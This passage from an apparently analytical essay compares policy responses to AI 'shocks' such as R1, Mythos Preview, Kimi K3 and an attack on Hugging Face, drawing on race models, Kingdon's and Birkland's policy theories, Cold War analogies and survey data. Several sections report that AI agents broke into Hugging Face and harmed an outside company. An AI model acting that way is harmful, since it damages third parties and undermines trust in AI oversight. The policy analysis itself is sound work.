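All these models assume that people respond sensibly to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption with pairs of volunteers. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

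The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. A separate measure of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponents. In one analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 per cent when the players were level and the player's own last choice had been safe. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this finding is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

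The experiment fits the reaction to R1 better than the reaction to Hugging Face. Players watched their rival closely and largely ignored an increase in danger. However, each player's risk affected only that player. The experiment did not include a disaster that would also hurt the opponent, which would give both players a reason to slow down. Volunteers playing a short game also have much less at stake than a company whose software has just attacked another business.

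### Why ready-made policies matter

The race models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Real governments contain people who want different things, and political scientists have studied how a sudden event helps some of them get the policies they want.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy change. Kingdon described three mostly separate "streams": problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning which party governs, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is. Policy can change when the three meet. These opportunities are short, so people with a finished proposal have a large advantage over people who still have to write one.

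In January 2025, R1 created a problem for which tighter chip controls, fewer regulations and more data centres were all available as solutions. Trump, who favoured deregulation, had just taken office. Safety policies were also available, in California's SB 53 and the federal reporting duty that Trump had just revoked. California passed its bill, but the federal government did not restore the reporting duty. Since both had a safety policy available, the difference between them was political.

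Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm, or reveal possible harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. R1's release on 20 January fits this definition poorly, because most politicians and investors noticed it only a week later. The market fall of 27 January fits much better, with shareholders as the group harmed. That helps to explain why the discussion was about American industry.

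The attack on Hugging Face had an obvious victim, but the public learned about it in stages over about six weeks. With Mythos Preview, there was no accident, and the public learned of a possible harm from a company announcement.

Birkland revised part of his theory in a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. He argued that a large event becomes a symbol, and that people in a policy debate give it whatever meaning suits their goals, rather than learning from it what the real problem is, as he had previously assumed. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, for example, revived arguments about nuclear power in Japan, the United States and Europe, but countries drew different conclusions from it. R1 is a good example of such a symbol. Trump used it to support deregulation, Amodei to support chip controls and Connor Leahy to support a global ban on superintelligence.

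The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year. DeLeo and colleagues contrast this with American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem often does. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits that finding, since its pauses became broader as incidents accumulated over the summer.

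*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a natural disaster or industrial accident. The AI industry's political funds did something similar in 2025 when they campaigned against state safety laws.

DeLeo and colleagues point out that governments often respond to a disaster by giving more money to existing programmes without asking whether those programmes work. More safety spending after a shock would therefore count as a safety response here, but it would not prove that anyone had learned from the event.

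### Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis

Two Cold War events seem to show the contrast between news of a rival's progress and news of a shared danger. Sputnik was news of a rival's progress. According to RUSI's commentary on R1, President Dwight Eisenhower argued in 1958 that American leadership and security would be at risk if the Soviet lead in space technology lasted. That year Congress created NASA and paid for more science education.

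The Cuban missile crisis was a shock that revealed danger. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their governments. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

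The contrast is weaker than it first appears. A year after Sputnik, the same three countries opened talks on a test ban and stopped testing for almost three years, so a shock about a rival's progress did not prevent restraint. Because of those talks, the policy behind the 1963 treaty was already developed when the 1962 crisis came, as Kingdon's theory would suggest. The crisis led to both better communication and faster racing. The countries kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union, which had backed down from a weaker position, built missiles quickly for the rest of the decade, and by the early 1970s it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

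The AI cases differ from both events because private companies built R1, Mythos Preview and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In 1962, two governments controlled the missiles and could negotiate about them. The closest parallel to the 1963 hotline is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

### Five AI shocks compared

The next table compares five shocks on six possible causes. Each cell records the dominant interpretation at the time, and several entries are judgement calls.

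| | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2022–23) | R1 (January 2025) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hugging Face (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main news** | New abilities and possible danger | A rival's progress | Danger | A rival's progress | Danger |
| **Visible harm** | Little | Investors' losses | None at the announcement | None outside tests | A break-in at a real company |
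| **Developer** | American | Chinese | American | Chinese | American |
| **Ready policies and advocates** | Audits and test reports, from safety researchers | Deregulation and chip controls, from officials and companies | Limited release, from Anthropic | Sanctions and bans, from officials | Pauses and tighter isolation, from companies and researchers |
| **Who stood to gain** | Safety researchers and large AI companies | Companies wanting fewer rules, and supporters of chip controls | Organisations with early access | American sellers of closed models | Safety and security specialists |
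| **US president** | Biden | Trump | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| **Main response** | Reporting duty and safety institutes | Promise of faster releases, more talk of rivalry | Restricted access | Threats against Chinese companies | Training pauses, later more safety staff |

#### Danger or a rival's progress

The distinction between news of danger and news of a rival's progress fits four of the cases well, but it is partly circular. R1 was also news of danger, because its safeguards were weak. Calling it news of a rival's progress describes how Americans chose to read it, and that choice is what needs explaining. Mythos Preview is similar, because Chris McGuire took it as a sign that the American lead was growing. GPT-4 fits neither category neatly, because it worried safety researchers and also intensified the competition between laboratories that their open letter complained about.

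#### Visible harm

The Hugging Face attack was the only shock in which the AI system itself harmed an outside party. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview prompted a safety response without visible harm, so such harm is not necessary. It does not guarantee a safety response either. In November 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to attacks that used Chinese models by saying that America must stay ahead.

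#### Whose model it was

If threats against a Chinese company count as racing, the developer's nationality matches the response in all five cases. They don't count by the measures used earlier, because they neither speed up American companies nor loosen the rules on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would count them, because they say a country that wants to win a race has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg called for both: "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

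Part of the reason may be that the United States has less control over Chinese companies than over its own. OpenAI could pause its own training, and the US government could regulate it, but no American could order Moonshot to pause. The United States can respond to a Chinese company with chip controls and sanctions, or by encouraging its own companies to go faster.

However, a rival's nationality does not explain racing between American companies, which reportedly contributed to OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025. Nor does it explain why DeepSeek V4, a strong Chinese model, caused little alarm.

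#### Ready policies and their advocates

Ready-made policies explain why American politicians could connect R1 with their existing aims so quickly.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is the hardest case for this explanation, because the company had already dropped its pledge to pause, which was its ready-made policy. A company that controls its own computers can act without the coalition needed to pass a law, so Kingdon's theory applies better to governments than to companies.

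#### Who gained

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the idea of giving up safety rules to win the race survives because it serves powerful people, freeing companies from oversight and giving politicians a simple story. He thinks it fails even as a national security policy, because AI abilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

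The reaction to R1 fits his account, as do the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against cheap Chinese models after Kimi K3. The pauses of 2026 fit it badly because they delayed products that the companies wanted to sell. The pauses may still have been self-interested, since a pause could improve a company's reputation with regulators, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a government-backed slowdown expect it to protect established companies from competition. But if both racing and pausing count as self-interest, then self-interest cannot explain why a company chose one over the other.

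#### Who held office

Biden was president for only one of these shocks, and it was the only one that led to a binding federal duty to report safety tests. Who is president therefore probably matters a lot for federal rules. It explains much less about how companies behave, since they both raced and paused while Trump was in office. Trump's opposition to regulation also did not stop California from passing SB 53 or the Senate from rejecting the ban on state AI laws.

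#### Too few cases

The table's five cases are too few to separate the effects of six causes. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has at most five of them. Some causes also nearly always appear together. Both Chinese models in the table were news of a rival's progress, and none of the American ones were mainly that, so the table cannot show whether Americans were reacting to the progress or to the country it came from.

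The shocks were not independent either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the same day that Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and officials dealt with both over the following weeks. The choice of cases also favours shocks that got a strong response. A fair test would include many releases that few people remember.

The most informative new case would be a serious accident caused by a Chinese company's AI, with an American victim and no sign of intent. If the US government responded with sanctions and calls to move faster, the company's nationality would seem to have influenced the response more than the danger did. Joint testing or new domestic safety rules would suggest the opposite.

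### Whether race framing moves the public

Kingdon's politics stream includes the public mood, so race framing could work by changing what voters want. The best recent survey shows that many people put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies. Each policy aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

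People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two policy features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, although its politicians had been talking about a race with China all year. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in five of the other countries preferred international ones.

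The survey did not test race framing, which would have required telling a random half of the respondents that a rival country was catching up and comparing their answers with everyone else's. No matching survey exists from before R1, so the preference for safety could have been even stronger in 2024. The results do show that, after eleven months of race talk, the American public did not put innovation first.

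The response to a shock may depend less on public opinion than on the views of a small group of decision-makers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Most politicians, investors and executives, who made the decisions in the first weeks after R1, come from this group. Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparison exploratory, and the views of well-paid managers in a survey may differ from those of senators or the head of OpenAI.

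People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable cared more about safety. This is some evidence that an accident like the Hugging Face one could change voters' priorities. But people who already prefer safety may also be quicker to notice risks.

### Can racing and safety grow together?

A shock could push a company towards both racing and safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the best argument that the two support each other. Researchers need advanced models to study how to control them, because results from weaker models may not carry over. Advanced models may also do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing the race would also slow safety research, and would bring less benefit than it seems to.

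R1 supports part of this argument, since its release made new safety research possible at universities. Racing also brings in revenue, and a company with ten times the revenue can hire more safety researchers without taking anyone off its products.

The race models mostly exclude this possibility by assumption. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every gain in safety reduces speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. AI companies' resources were growing fast in 2025, so safety budgets could have grown even if their share of the total fell.

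But a larger safety budget does not always make AI safer. Suppose a company spends $100 million on making its models more capable and $5 million on safety, and a year later spends $200 million and $8 million. Its safety budget has grown by 60 per cent, but safety's share of the total has fallen from 4.8 to 3.8 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, the danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of safety research, so the company has become safer only if $8 million is enough to keep up with much stronger models. They also find that faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but that a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as companies can improve their models.

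Extra safety spending is also a poor substitute for testing time. A company in a hurry can hire twice as many testers, but it can't give them extra months with a model without delaying the release.
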